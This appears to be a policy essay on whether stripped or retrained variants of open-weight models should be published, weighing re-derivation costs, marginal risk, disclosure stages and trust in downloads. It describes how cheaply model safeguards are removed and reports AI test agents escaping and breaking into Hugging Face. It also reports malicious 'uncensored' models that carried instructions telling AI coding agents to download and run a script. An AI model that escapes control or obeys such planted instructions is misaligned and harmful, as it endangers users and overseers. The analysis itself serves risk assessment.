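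Righetti and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison exaggerates the AI system's contribution. Another team had published code for fine-tuning Evo 2 between the two attempts, so Lukosiute started with part of the method. She had also worked as an AI engineer, and someone with no experience in either field might not have succeeded. Her model became clearly better at predicting the viruses in its training data, but its improvement on viruses it had not seen was not statistically significant. She spent little and finished quickly, but she could not be sure that her variant was equivalent to the earlier one. Righetti and colleagues consider the misuse risk low because other public models already outperform the fine-tuned Evo 2.

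Maiwald and colleagues studied restoration costs more systematically. They trained their own protein models at five sizes, some without viral proteins, and measured how much fine-tuning on the missing data was needed to match an unfiltered model's performance. Even the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, needed no more than 20 GPU hours, which cost $47 to $79. Larger models needed more computing, with the largest requiring roughly three to six times as much as the second-largest. Restoration could therefore become expensive for much larger models, although the largest model in the study is tiny by the standards of language models.

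These cases suggest that restoring withheld knowledge isn't always expensive. It was cheap here because the missing data was public and already in a form suitable for training. Maiwald and colleagues therefore leave the cost of finding and preparing data out of their estimate, but note that this omission may not be justified for other kinds of models. Practical knowledge of how to make a weapon work is much less likely to be available in a public database that is ready for training.

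### Publishing a restored variant

Filtering protects an open model only by adding to the re-derivation cost. Suppose it costs *s* to remove a model's refusals and a further *r* to restore the knowledge that the developer filtered out. An attacker would pay *s* without filtering and *s* + *r* with it, so filtering's entire protection is *r*. If a researcher restores the knowledge to test the defence and then publishes the resulting model, everyone else can download it, and *r* falls to zero for them.

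If *r* is $30,000, mostly for data and expert time, each group that downloads the variant saves that amount. Groups that could never have raised the money or found the experts to make the variant can now get it too. The filtered original is still online and still lacks the dangerous knowledge, but nobody who wants that knowledge has any reason to start from it.

The stronger a defence is, therefore, the more other people gain from access to a variant that defeats it. A variant that only undoes ordinary refusal training saves them at most a few thousand dollars in computing, because undoing that training never cost more. If the defence is strong, it is much less plausible that they could make the variant themselves.

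Publishing part of the recipe can also remove most of *r*. If data is the main expense, publishing the data set does nearly as much damage as publishing the checkpoint. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents their filter had removed. Maiwald and colleagues did not release their models, their filtered or withheld data, or their fine-tuning code.

Withholding data helps only to the extent that others would need money and work to replace it, and the amount they need can fall quickly. Black and colleagues deliberately kept their viral data set private, but Lukosiute had Claude Code build a similar one from public sources. The $760 and the weekend spent on the project include that work.

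## Why might withholding a re-derivable variant achieve little?

Withholding a dangerous variant achieves little if the people its makers want to stop can easily make their own. As an argument against restriction, this has four premises:

1. People who would misuse the variant can get an equivalent without the makers' help.
2. Getting an equivalent costs them little.
3. Withholding the makers' copy therefore stops few of them.
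4. Withholding has costs of its own, and they fall mostly on people who mean no harm.

If all four are true, the makers give up something useful and get almost no safety in return. This holds even if the stripped model is very dangerous, because one more copy of it could still make no difference.

The claim that withholding the variant stops few people is the most open to doubt. It holds only if nearly everyone who would do serious harm with the variant is also able and willing to make it.

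### The marginal-risk framework

The argument grew out of a wider debate about whether developers should publish model weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Its method was adapted from threat modelling in computer security. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, though more than half were academics.

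They complained that studies of the dangers of open models often didn't compare the models with what was already available. For example, a language model may give accurate information about a dangerous virus, but the same information may be on Wikipedia. They examined seven studies, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They add that those six were not necessarily wrong, only insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

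The framework has six steps. Suppose a research team has stripped GLM-5.3, as Anthropic's team did, and wants to know what publishing its copy would add.

1. **Identify the threat.** The team names a kind of misuse and the people who would attempt it. Here it might be a criminal group that wants to break into company networks.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** If the team published nothing, the group could still download GLM-5.3 and disguise its requests, which worked in most of Anthropic's tests. It could also download one of the modified versions that other developers released within days, or use ordinary hacking tools.
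3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies fix known flaws, arrange their defences in layers so that one failure isn't fatal, and pay outsiders who report bugs. These work in the same way whichever model the attacker uses.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** In Anthropic's tests, stripping worked only slightly better than the best technique that left the weights unchanged. The group would also save between $1,200 and $4,400 in computing, plus an engineer's time. Anthropic's tests did not measure whether real attackers do more damage with the stripped model.
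5. **Ask how easily defenders could deal with the added risk.** They could run the same model on their own software and fix the flaws it finds. They could not recall the published copy.
6. **State the uncertainties.** The main ones are whether the versions already online work as well as the team's tested copy, and how many criminal groups have nobody who could make one.

Given these answers, publishing the team's copy adds little for a group with a capable engineer. For a group without one, it also adds little if the versions already online are good, but it could add a lot if they are mostly broken.

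In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples, and in one, the use of AI to find software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at this with an open model, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. GLM-5.3's success at building exploits has since made that finding out of date, even if their method is sound.

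Kapoor and colleagues' second example, sexual imagery of real people made without their consent, weakens any attempt to use the framework to argue that withholding variants is pointless. Open image models can run on a phone, and Kapoor and colleagues thought it generally infeasible to stop them from spreading. But they called a crackdown on distributing models specially tailored to make such images "feasible and warranted", because a published fine-tuned model makes the abuse much easier for non-experts. They therefore supported restricting variants of models that anyone could already download and fine-tune.

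### What withholding costs

Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it leaves out the benefits of releasing a model and the downsides of withholding it. The claim that withholding a variant does more harm than good therefore needs a separate argument.

One drawback of withholding a variant is that other researchers can't check the results. Kapoor and colleagues say that reproducible research depends on continued access to the specific models studied, and complain that developers of closed models undermine it by regularly retiring them. Withholding a variant has the same effect. For example, OpenAI reported that extra training had barely improved gpt-oss's hacking, but an outside researcher who suspects that the training was at fault rather than the model can't examine the hacking variant to find out.

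Withholding also slows work on tamper-resistant safeguards. Tse and colleagues say that auditors of open models need full access to the weights and internal states. If ten teams each repeated Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 from scratch, they would use 22,000 GPU hours in total and produce ten slightly different models, which would make their results harder to compare.

A large AI company can make whatever variants it needs, while a university group may lack both the chips and the engineers to do so. The group may not be able to use a closed model instead, because the developer's safety measures can make some research impossible. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2022 study that needed models without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech.

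If a criminal group can make its own stripped GLM-5.3 for $1,200, so can a university, which weakens the argument that withholding the model is a serious loss to research. Withholding can still hinder researchers more than criminals, even when both can afford to make a variant. A criminal can use any stripped model that works, but a researcher checking a published result needs the same checkpoint, and may also need an ethics board's approval before making a dangerous model.

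If the makers gave vetted researchers a copy of the variant, those researchers could replicate results and test defences without a public download. The drawbacks of withholding are therefore a stronger argument against keeping a variant entirely secret than against restricting access to it.

### When safeguards stop the defenders

In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI test escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models. They performed many thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face's security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agents had done.

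According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, so the providers' safeguards, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", blocked the requests. One of the models was Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. The team then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the credentials mentioned in the log inside the company.

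CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* quotes Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue as writing that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers still have capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage.

The incident is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders, but weaker evidence that researchers should publish stripped variants. A defender needs a stripped variant only when the ordinary open models also refuse. Hugging Face does not mention modifying GLM-5.2, and SaferAI had found that the model refused none of its hacking tasks, so there were probably no refusals to remove. Hugging Face, which has an interest in the reputation of open models, itself wrote that the episode was no argument against safeguards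 on hosted models. CNA reports that OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access.

If the available open models did refuse, withholding a variant stripped of refusals could seriously harm a defender. Even a practised team would need about three days on an eight-chip machine to strip the refusals from GLM-5.3, which is too slow in the middle of an attack. Hugging Face advises having a capable model vetted and ready beforehand, and a defender who expected refusals would have to prepare a stripped model beforehand too.

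### Which baseline is right?

The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on what the model is compared with, and people who disagree about a release may be using different baselines. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, mentions two baselines from an earlier policy brief, closed models and pre-existing technologies. A variant of an open model can also be compared with other open models, including other variants of the same model.

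Some studies of uplift measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with AI than without it. This helps estimate how much risk AI has added in total, but it greatly overstates what withholding one variant could prevent, because people would still have every other model.

Web search was a more reasonable baseline in early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies that found language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack compared with the internet alone. Models have become much more capable since then, and anyone who can search the web can now download one. Comparing a new variant with web search would attribute to the variant help that existing open models already provide.

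It is harder to judge whether closed models belong in the baseline, because they count only to the extent that misusers can get dangerous help from them, which depends on their safeguards as well as their ability. Kapoor and colleagues argue that closed models can't be assumed safe, since safeguards on an API can fail. But the attacks that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude, so a Claude model of equal ability would have given the same attackers much less help. OpenAI compared its biology variant with a version of o3 that does not refuse, which was a fair test of ability but did not show that misusers already had equivalent help.

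A closed model can also disappear from the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against comparing open models only with what is currently available, because a provider can quickly withdraw a closed model but nobody can withdraw an open one. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two of the world's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government barred it from giving foreigners access (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The government had lifted the controls by June 30, according to a message from Anthropic that Willison (2026) quotes. Anyone who justified publishing an open variant that week by saying Mythos 5 was just as dangerous would have been comparing it with a model that nobody outside Anthropic could use.

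For a re-derivable variant, the best baseline is usually the most dangerous open model that the misuser could obtain and run. A skilled team's baseline also includes a stripped model that someone could make but hasn't, after accounting for the resources needed to make it. For people who can't make their own, the baseline includes such a model only once someone publishes it.

### How small increases add up

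Even with the right baseline, risk accumulates if that baseline consists of earlier releases defended with the same argument. Suppose researchers may publish anything that adds no more than 5% to the risk from what is already public, and every release adds exactly 5%. If the risk starts at 100, it reaches 163 after ten releases, 265 after twenty and 1,147 after fifty. Every release passes the test because the earlier ones have already raised the baseline.

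*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* gives this as a reason not to judge an open release by comparison with the developer's previous open releases, which it calls bad risk management. In the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues call this gradual increase in risk a "boiling frog" scenario. They propose setting a tolerable level of risk first and applying the marginal test within it. With a limit of 150 in the example, the first eight releases would bring the risk to 148. The ninth would raise it to 155, so the researchers would have to withhold that release even though it adds no larger a percentage than the others.

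Bengio and colleagues point out that better defences can keep marginal risk low as models improve, so the growth isn't inevitable. If defenders in the example reduced the risk by 5% between releases, the risk would stay almost level. Such a reduction is plausible in hacking, where defenders can use new models to fix old flaws, but only if they keep up.

A fixed limit is hard to apply because nobody can measure the risk from a model to within 5%, and somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Tse and colleagues say that no one has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They propose suspending a release when a model crosses a "red line" in a field such as hacking or biology, and periodically reviewing whether successive releases have changed the appropriate threshold. If a model turns out to be over the line after its release, withholding a stripped variant could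 not bring the risk back under the limit.

Tse and colleagues would allow an unrestricted release only if the risk is acceptable for both the original model and its likely modifications, including malicious ones. If developers applied this rule properly, they would have judged the risk from any ordinary variant stripped of its safeguards to be acceptable before releasing the original, so whether to withhold that variant would matter much less. The rule's usefulness depends on how well developers estimate the worst case before release, which few have tried to do.

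The risks from stripped variants of a single model don't compound, because the variants have no new capabilities. The hundredth stripped copy of GLM-5.3 adds almost no risk beyond that of the first few good ones. The risk rises mainly when a developer publishes a more capable starting model.

One team can build a capability-elicited variant from another team's published variant, so the gains can compound. Suppose researchers decide that a variant is safe to publish if an outsider could make it for less than $25,000. One team adds $20,000 worth of biology training to an open model and publishes the result. A second team adds another $20,000 worth to that variant, and so on for five rounds in total. Each variant falls under the limit when its makers measure the cost from the previous one. But an outsider would have had to spend $100,000 to make the last variant from the original model, and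 can now get it for free.

Measuring the cost from the original developer's release would prevent this, since the second variant would already cost $40,000 and fail the test. For the last team's decision alone, $20,000 is an accurate estimate of what withholding would make misusers spend, because they would start from the latest public variant. Measuring from the latest variant is still a bad rule for all five teams, because each team that follows it makes the next publication easier to defend.

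### "Someone else will do it"

Researchers who want to publish a variant can also argue that someone else will publish it if they don't. This replaceability argument is a forecast about other people, and sometimes a very good one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since its release. A team deciding whether to publish another such version hardly needs a forecast, because other people have already published similar ones.

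When nobody has published an equivalent variant yet, the chance that someone will depends mostly on how many people could make one. Suppose 500 other people can strip a certain model, and each independently has a 1% chance of publishing the result. The chance that at least one of them does is over 99%. Now suppose only five teams can make a certain biology variant, and each independently has a 5% chance of publishing it. If one team withholds its version, the chance that at least one of the other four publishes is about 19%. The argument that withholding achieves little is therefore much stronger for a stripped small model than for a variant that requires expert data.

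The value of withholding a variant also depends on how soon someone else will publish an equivalent. If that will happen within a week, there is reason to think withholding is futile, but if it will take a year, withholding could still be well worth it, provided defenders can use the time. Defenders did so during the five months before an open model roughly matched Mythos Preview.

The replaceability argument has a further problem when the people making the forecast are also the people it is about. If all five biology teams accept the argument, each publishes because it expects the others to, and each turns out to be right. But nobody would have published if all five had rejected it. The argument therefore can't excuse any of the teams that publish, because the forecast is accurate only as long as they all act on it.

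AI companies are in a similar position when they release open models. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can openly release a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Their later article gives a possible example. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting tests comparable to OpenAI's. Özcan and colleagues take this as a reason for common standards, so that no company could point to a less careful rival as proof that its own caution is pointless.

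The right conclusion depends on whether the other actors would respond. A handful of companies or research groups know each other and can agree on rules, and one group's restraint may encourage the rest. Hundreds of anonymous hobbyists can't make such an agreement, and few would notice that a research team had withheld its copy. "Someone else will do it" is therefore a reasonable argument when the others are hobbyists, but one of five known laboratories should ask the other four before making it.

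### Availability tests in export controls

Export-control officials face the same question about physical goods, since banning the sale of something buyers can easily get elsewhere mainly hurts the seller. US export regulations have a test for this called foreign availability, which is met when an item of comparable quality is in fact available from non-US sources in quantities large enough to make the US control ineffective.

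In January 2025 the US government applied similar reasoning to AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) introduced controls on advanced chips and on the weights of certain closed models. The law firm Faegre Drinker describes these models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, the controls did not cover models whose weights were freely available to the public.

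According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, so the threshold would rise as developers published larger open models. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer have needed a licence.

This exemption is the marginal-risk argument in legal form, and it has the same weakness as the 5% rule. Each large open release would have exempted more closed models from control, with no upper limit. The amount of computing used in training is also a crude measure of whether two models are equivalent. A model trained with less computing can be better at hacking, and stripping a model's safeguards takes so little computing that the total hardly changes.

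The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) extended its controls on foreign-made weights to versions modified by fine-tuning or compression. The AGORA policy database lists the rule as defunct. The rule also restricted chip exports around the world, so its end isn't evidence that the availability test was a mistake.

The export-control order that made Anthropic switch off its models in June 2026 named two models instead of setting a general threshold. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive* that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had considered what else was available.

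Both the foreign availability test and the 2025 exemption depend on what others have produced or published. Re-derivability is a looser standard, because it also counts what others could make but may not have made. A research team could adopt the stricter standard by asking whether a comparable variant is already online. Stripped copies of GLM-5.3 would probably meet that standard within days of the model's release, provided someone had checked that the public versions worked. OpenAI's biology variant is a harder case, because a stripped copy of gpt-oss lacks the extra training in biology.

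## What does a finished checkpoint give that a recipe does not?

A finished checkpoint spares its user all the work of making the variant, while a recipe spares them only part of it. Supporters of restriction can therefore accept that a variant is re-derivable and still argue that access to it provides uplift. A misuser who would have given up halfway, or made a bad copy without noticing, gains a good deal from a checkpoint that somebody else has finished and tested.

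The makers can also disclose a variant in stages instead of publishing everything or nothing. Each stage removes a different part of the work needed to re-derive the variant.

### The ladder of disclosure

| What the makers publish | What outsiders no longer have to do | What they still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The claim that the variant works | Find out whether it is worth trying | Choose a method and do all the work |
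| An outline of the method | Compare different methods | Find settings, get data, train and test |
| Code and settings | Write and debug software, and make most of the failed attempts | Get data, train and test |
| Training data | Collect examples or pay experts to write them | Train and test |
| The checkpoint, with test results | Train, and do most of the testing | Run the model |

OpenAI stopped at the outline for its gpt-oss variants. FAR.AI went as far as code, with its public package for stripping models.

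A team could publish a checkpoint and keep the code and data to itself. Its users would have a working model but couldn't repeat the work on a newer one, and open models go out of date quickly. Nobody can turn a stripped GLM-5.2 into a stripped GLM-5.3, but a method that worked on the older model has a fair chance of working on the newer one. For a skilled team, the recipe may therefore be more useful than the checkpoint in the long run. Someone who can't train models gets almost nothing from the recipe, but can use the checkpoint until something better comes out.

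### Ideas, data and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the ways true information can cause harm, and three of its types help distinguish the effects of each stage of disclosure. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk even without a detailed specification. Bostrom's example is the idea of building a bomb from nuclear fission, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. He adds that just showing something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it. The claim that a variant works and the outline of the method are both idea hazards, and they mainly help people who already have the skills to act on them.

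A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Code, settings and training data fit this description well. A checkpoint fits it less well because it is ready to run, whereas someone still has to build what a blueprint describes.

An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a particularly potent idea or piece of data, even if it is already known. Bostrom explains that an adversary faces a vast search among possible ways of doing harm, and that pointing to the best ones shortens the search. An attention hazard can exist even when everything is already available, which is a problem for the argument that publishing a re-derivable variant does no harm because others can get it anyway. If hundreds of stripped models are online and a famous laboratory announces which one is best at hacking, it adds no capability but saves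 misusers the trouble of comparing them.

Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, in his view a rather dull book, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A laboratory that announces a variant too dangerous to release takes the same risk. It could avoid the risk by saying nothing, but then outsiders couldn't learn from the test or criticise it.

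Bostrom catalogued these hazards and explicitly did not try to say how common or serious they are. His catalogue shows that "it's already public" is an incomplete defence, but not how much harm publication would do in a given case.

### Compute, failed attempts and expert data

A finished checkpoint saves compute, which is the easiest saving to price and often one of the smaller ones. The recipe alone would provide much of that saving. For GLM-5.3, a good enough recipe might have saved up to $3,200 of the $4,400, leaving only $1,200 for the finished checkpoint to save.

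Failed attempts multiply the cost of reproducing a checkpoint. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of getting one success is *c*/*p*. At $1,200 an attempt, someone who succeeds one time in four will spend $4,800 on average, while someone who succeeds nine times in ten will spend about $1,330. A recipe raises *p*, but someone who has the finished checkpoint doesn't need to make any attempts. The formula also assumes that people can recognise success, which is a large assumption for a novice.

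Reports of what didn't work also raise *p*. Wallace and colleagues report that letting several copies of their biology variant vote on each answer did not improve its scores, so readers can skip that experiment. But a recipe prevents few failures when nearly every attempt works. OpenAI's team, for example, needed only mild adjustment of the settings to remove gpt-oss's refusals.

Data usually matters more for capability-elicited variants. A checkpoint gives its users the benefit of expert data without showing them the data. Wallace and colleagues say that their results help estimate an upper bound on the uplift to novices, because a novice working alone probably couldn't have assembled some of the biology data and would probably end up with a worse model. If OpenAI published the checkpoint, novices would have the model that they probably couldn't have made themselves.

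A skilled team might prefer the data set to the checkpoint, because it could reuse the data to train later open models. Whether publishing the data or the checkpoint is worse therefore depends on whether the makers worry more about skilled teams or novices.

### Proof that the variant works

Anyone can check whether a stripped model has stopped refusing by asking it something it used to refuse. Checking whether its answers are right is much harder. OpenAI could test its biology variant because it had questions with known answers, scores from human experts for comparison, and SecureBio to run further tests. A novice has none of these and cannot easily tell confident but wrong laboratory advice from correct advice.

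Even someone with a suitable test would need many questions to detect a small difference between two versions of a model. If one version answers 60% of questions correctly and the other 65%, a tester would need roughly 1,500 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Giving both versions the same questions would reduce the number somewhat, but the tester would still need an answer key.

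When a checkpoint comes with test results, those results describe that exact file. Someone who follows the recipe probably gets a similar model, but a mistake in the data or settings could make it worse without any obvious sign. For a novice in biology, knowing how well the model works may be the most valuable thing a checkpoint gives that a recipe doesn't.

Makers who withhold a checkpoint can still spare others some of this work by publishing its score on a public test. Anyone re-deriving the variant can run the same test and stop when they reach that score. A score on a private test is less useful to them, because they can't run the test on their own version.

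Most of OpenAI's biology tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, so a high score doesn't show that the variant could help a novice complete the dangerous work itself. Test results can also discourage misusers, as OpenAI's hacking results should.

Validation probably matters less in hacking than in biology. An attacker can often find out whether an exploit works by trying it on their own copy of the software. In biology, testing takes a laboratory, materials and weeks of work, and a failed experiment may not show whether the model or the person was at fault.

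### Trust in the source

People who want a stripped model and can't make one usually have to get it from a stranger, because the original developer is unlikely to supply it. One danger is that the download contains malware. In November 2026, security researcher Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* described a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), all five were advertised as "uncensored", meaning that they would not refuse requests.

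Two of the models came with a hidden Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) reports that the program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures through the webcam. Both models worked normally until November 26, when the attacker altered the template that formats each conversation. From then on, they began every reply with a command that would unpack and start the program. The other three models contained hidden instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script.

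The word "victims" in the title of Düzgün's report overstates the harm. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* explains that chatting with either of the two models did not infect a computer unless the user also ran the command. ThreatRoundup adds that copies downloaded before November 26 contained the hidden program but not the trigger. The two models account for 1,946 of the downloads, but most of their users had probably never seen the command, because Düzgün published the report only a day after the trigger was added.

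Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). But an identical copy of one of the malicious files was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models, where the page showed 173 downloads.

The risk from any one download still seems small. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. If Hugging Face hosted 5,000 such models, five malicious ones would be one in a thousand. But a scan finds only the kinds of attack it was built to detect, so the true number could be higher.

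Popularity is a poor guide to which models are safe. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) exposed a fake copy of an OpenAI model that installed password-stealing software. Its description was copied almost word for word from OpenAI's. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, and that both numbers are suspected to have been inflated. Researchers found similar malicious code in six more repositories, one of which advertised an "uncensored" model.

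The platform's own checks can fail too. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models whose malicious code got past Hugging Face's scanner and apparently went unnoticed for more than eight months. The models looked more like a researcher's demonstration than a real attack, but an attacker could have used the same method. Pillar Security, which studies attacks on AI systems, warns that a repository can display a clean template on its web page to hide a malicious one.

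A file scan also can't detect whether somebody has trained a hidden behaviour into the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass through many hands, which makes it easier for one person to add a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances.

A stripped checkpoint from a well-known laboratory would be worth more to a misuser than the number of similar public models suggests, because the laboratory's name would give some assurance that the file was safe to open and that somebody competent had tested it. But misusers may not care enough about this to change their plans. The thousands of downloads of the malicious models suggest that many people will take a stripped model from a source they know little about.

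Users can get some of the same assurance in easier ways. Düzgün released a free tool that checks model files for hidden programs and suspicious instructions, and can produce a cleaned copy. A skilled user can also download the original weights from the developer and remove the safeguards themselves. For that user, a trusted source is worth at most the effort of making their own version.

Assurance can also spread separately from the checkpoint. KIberblick identified the copy on Ollama by its checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents and, in practice, unique to them. A laboratory that publishes the checksum of a withheld variant helps approved researchers confirm that they have the right file. If the variant ever leaks, people who want to misuse it can use the same checksum to identify genuine copies.

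Withdrawing an official copy removes some of this assurance even though other copies survive. CyberStrikeAI, a hacking toolset that uses AI, had been free to download since late 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Creator Shuts Down Open-Source AI Offensive Framework* reports that the toolset's owner, ThreatBook, withdrew the free version on November 26, 2026, because attackers were using it. ThreatBook warned users that copies appearing elsewhere might not be safe. The company still sells a closed version, so it has a commercial reason to make the free copies sound risky, but the warning is reasonable because anyone who finds a copy now has to decide whether to trust whoever posted it.

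### Avoiding visible steps

A misuser who downloads a finished checkpoint avoids the traces that making one can leave. Renting chips usually requires an account and a payment, and a specialist paid to write biology exercises knows about the project.

Not having to rent chips for fine-tuning may be only a small advantage of a finished checkpoint. Removing a small model's safeguards may require no rented chips at all. For a model as large as GLM-5.3, most people would have to rent chips just to run the finished copy. A rental company may also see only how many chips a customer uses and for how long, in which case a few hundred GPU hours of fine-tuning would look like thousands of legitimate jobs.

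The saving should be largest for a variant that takes a lot of training or specialist help to make but little compute to run, such as a small model with expert biology training. Even then, a trace of that work helps only if somebody is looking for it and can tell what it means. This is a plausible reason for withholding such a checkpoint, but it depends on guesses about how well anyone monitors these steps.

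### When the makers' own recipe makes a variant cheap

A team can make its own variant easy to re-derive by publishing the recipe, then cite that ease as a reason to publish the checkpoint too. This argument is circular, because the variant is easy to re-derive only as a result of what the team has already published.

Suppose a biology variant would cost an outsider $150,000 to make before its makers disclosed anything. Each stage of disclosure lowers that figure:

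| After the makers publish | Remaining cost to an outsider | Saving from this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $150,000 | – |
| The claim and an outline | $130,000 | $20,000 |
| Code and settings | $90,000 | $40,000 |
| Training data | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| The checkpoint | $0 | $20,000 |

Suppose also that the makers have a rule that they may publish any checkpoint an outsider could make for less than $25,000. If they apply the rule after releasing the data, the checkpoint passes, because the remaining cost is $20,000. The same checkpoint would have failed by a wide margin if they had applied the rule at the start, so the result depends on the order of publication.

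Applying the $25,000 limit to each stage would not fully solve the problem, because the makers could publish the data in four parts worth $17,500 each, and every part would pass. As with the chain of biology variants built on one another, the limit works only if the makers measure from the start, which here is before their first disclosure.

The makers could reply that once the data is public, withholding the checkpoint can cost a misuser at most $20,000, however much the variant would have cost a year earlier. They are right, and this matters to a team deciding what to do after an ill-judged release. But the $20,000 measures only what withholding the checkpoint would still achieve. It can't show that publishing the variant was harmless, because the makers themselves removed the other $130,000 of the misuser's costs by publishing the data. A team that expects to use this reply later should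 also count the release of the checkpoint among the downsides of publishing the recipe.

Makers who use re-derivability to justify publishing a variant should judge how hard it was to re-derive before they disclosed any of the recipe. Otherwise they can make almost any variant pass by releasing enough of the recipe first.

If an unrelated team independently publishes the same method, re-deriving the variant takes less work, and its makers may use the lower estimate. Lukosiute, for example, could fairly count another team's code for fine-tuning Evo 2 as already available, but the team that published it could not.

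Deciding which copies count as independent is harder. Bostrom's point about demonstrations implies that some teams will try something only because they have heard that it worked. If a laboratory announces a variant in January and three groups publish copies by June, the announcement may have prompted some of those copies even if the laboratory released no code. Copies that cite the laboratory's paper or follow its outline should not count in the laboratory's favour. For the others, the laboratory would have to estimate whether they would have appeared anyway, and it has an obvious interest in concluding that they would.

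Bostrom discusses a similar problem in military research, where a country's own inventions can leak to its enemies. He suggests that a country with a large lead in conventional weapons might make itself less safe by inventing the fission bomb long before its rivals could have. Safety researchers are in a comparable position if they build a variant years before anyone else would.

### Are the savings now close to zero for stripped variants?

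Supporters of publication have a good reply to much of this. Removing ordinary refusal training from a small model already costs almost nothing, so a finished checkpoint would save its user perhaps an evening's work. The technique was already widely known, so the makers of a new stripped copy could show that it was cheap without relying on their own disclosure.

The reply is stronger when the original model rarely refuses dangerous tasks, or when good copies with the refusals removed are already online, because even people who can't use the software can download such a model.

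For small models, the main advantage of a finished checkpoint over a recipe is trust. A novice choosing among strangers' uploads has a small chance of getting malware and a larger chance of getting a badly made model. A copy with a laboratory's name and test results would remove most of that uncertainty. The benefit is modest, since the novice can also try several models and keep the best.

The reply is less convincing for the largest models, which are harder to strip and expensive even to test. In the first days after a large model comes out, there may be no stripped copy, so a laboratory that published one would give misusers a head start. For GLM-5.3 the head start might have been only a few days, but the first public versions may not have worked as well as a copy that a professional team had tested.

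A model with strong tamper resistance would also be an exception, since a checkpoint from the team that broke the defence would save everyone else that work. Most such defences have so far been easy to undo, which supports the reply for now. But a researcher who has just found the first successful attack on a new defence can't cite the ease of older attacks as evidence that this one was easy.

The reply mostly fails for capability-elicited variants. A checkpoint saves an outsider little when the missing knowledge is already public, as it was for Evo 2's viruses. But it saves far more than computing time when the training relied on expert data and private tests, and a novice could not confirm that a substitute they trained themselves worked.

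## Do people use ready-made variants that they could make themselves?

Yes, people have downloaded ready-made variants millions of times, including image add-ons that take about 15 minutes to make. It is much less clear how many people would have given up without one, because the available studies count downloads and don't track what people do when a variant becomes unavailable.

### Counting stripped models

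In May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The site as a whole grew more slowly, nearly quadrupling from about 700,000 models in June 2024 (Lin, Li and colleagues, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 2025) to 2,669,509 in February 2026 (*Learning From the Best*, 2026). The edited models still make up only about 0.2% of the site.

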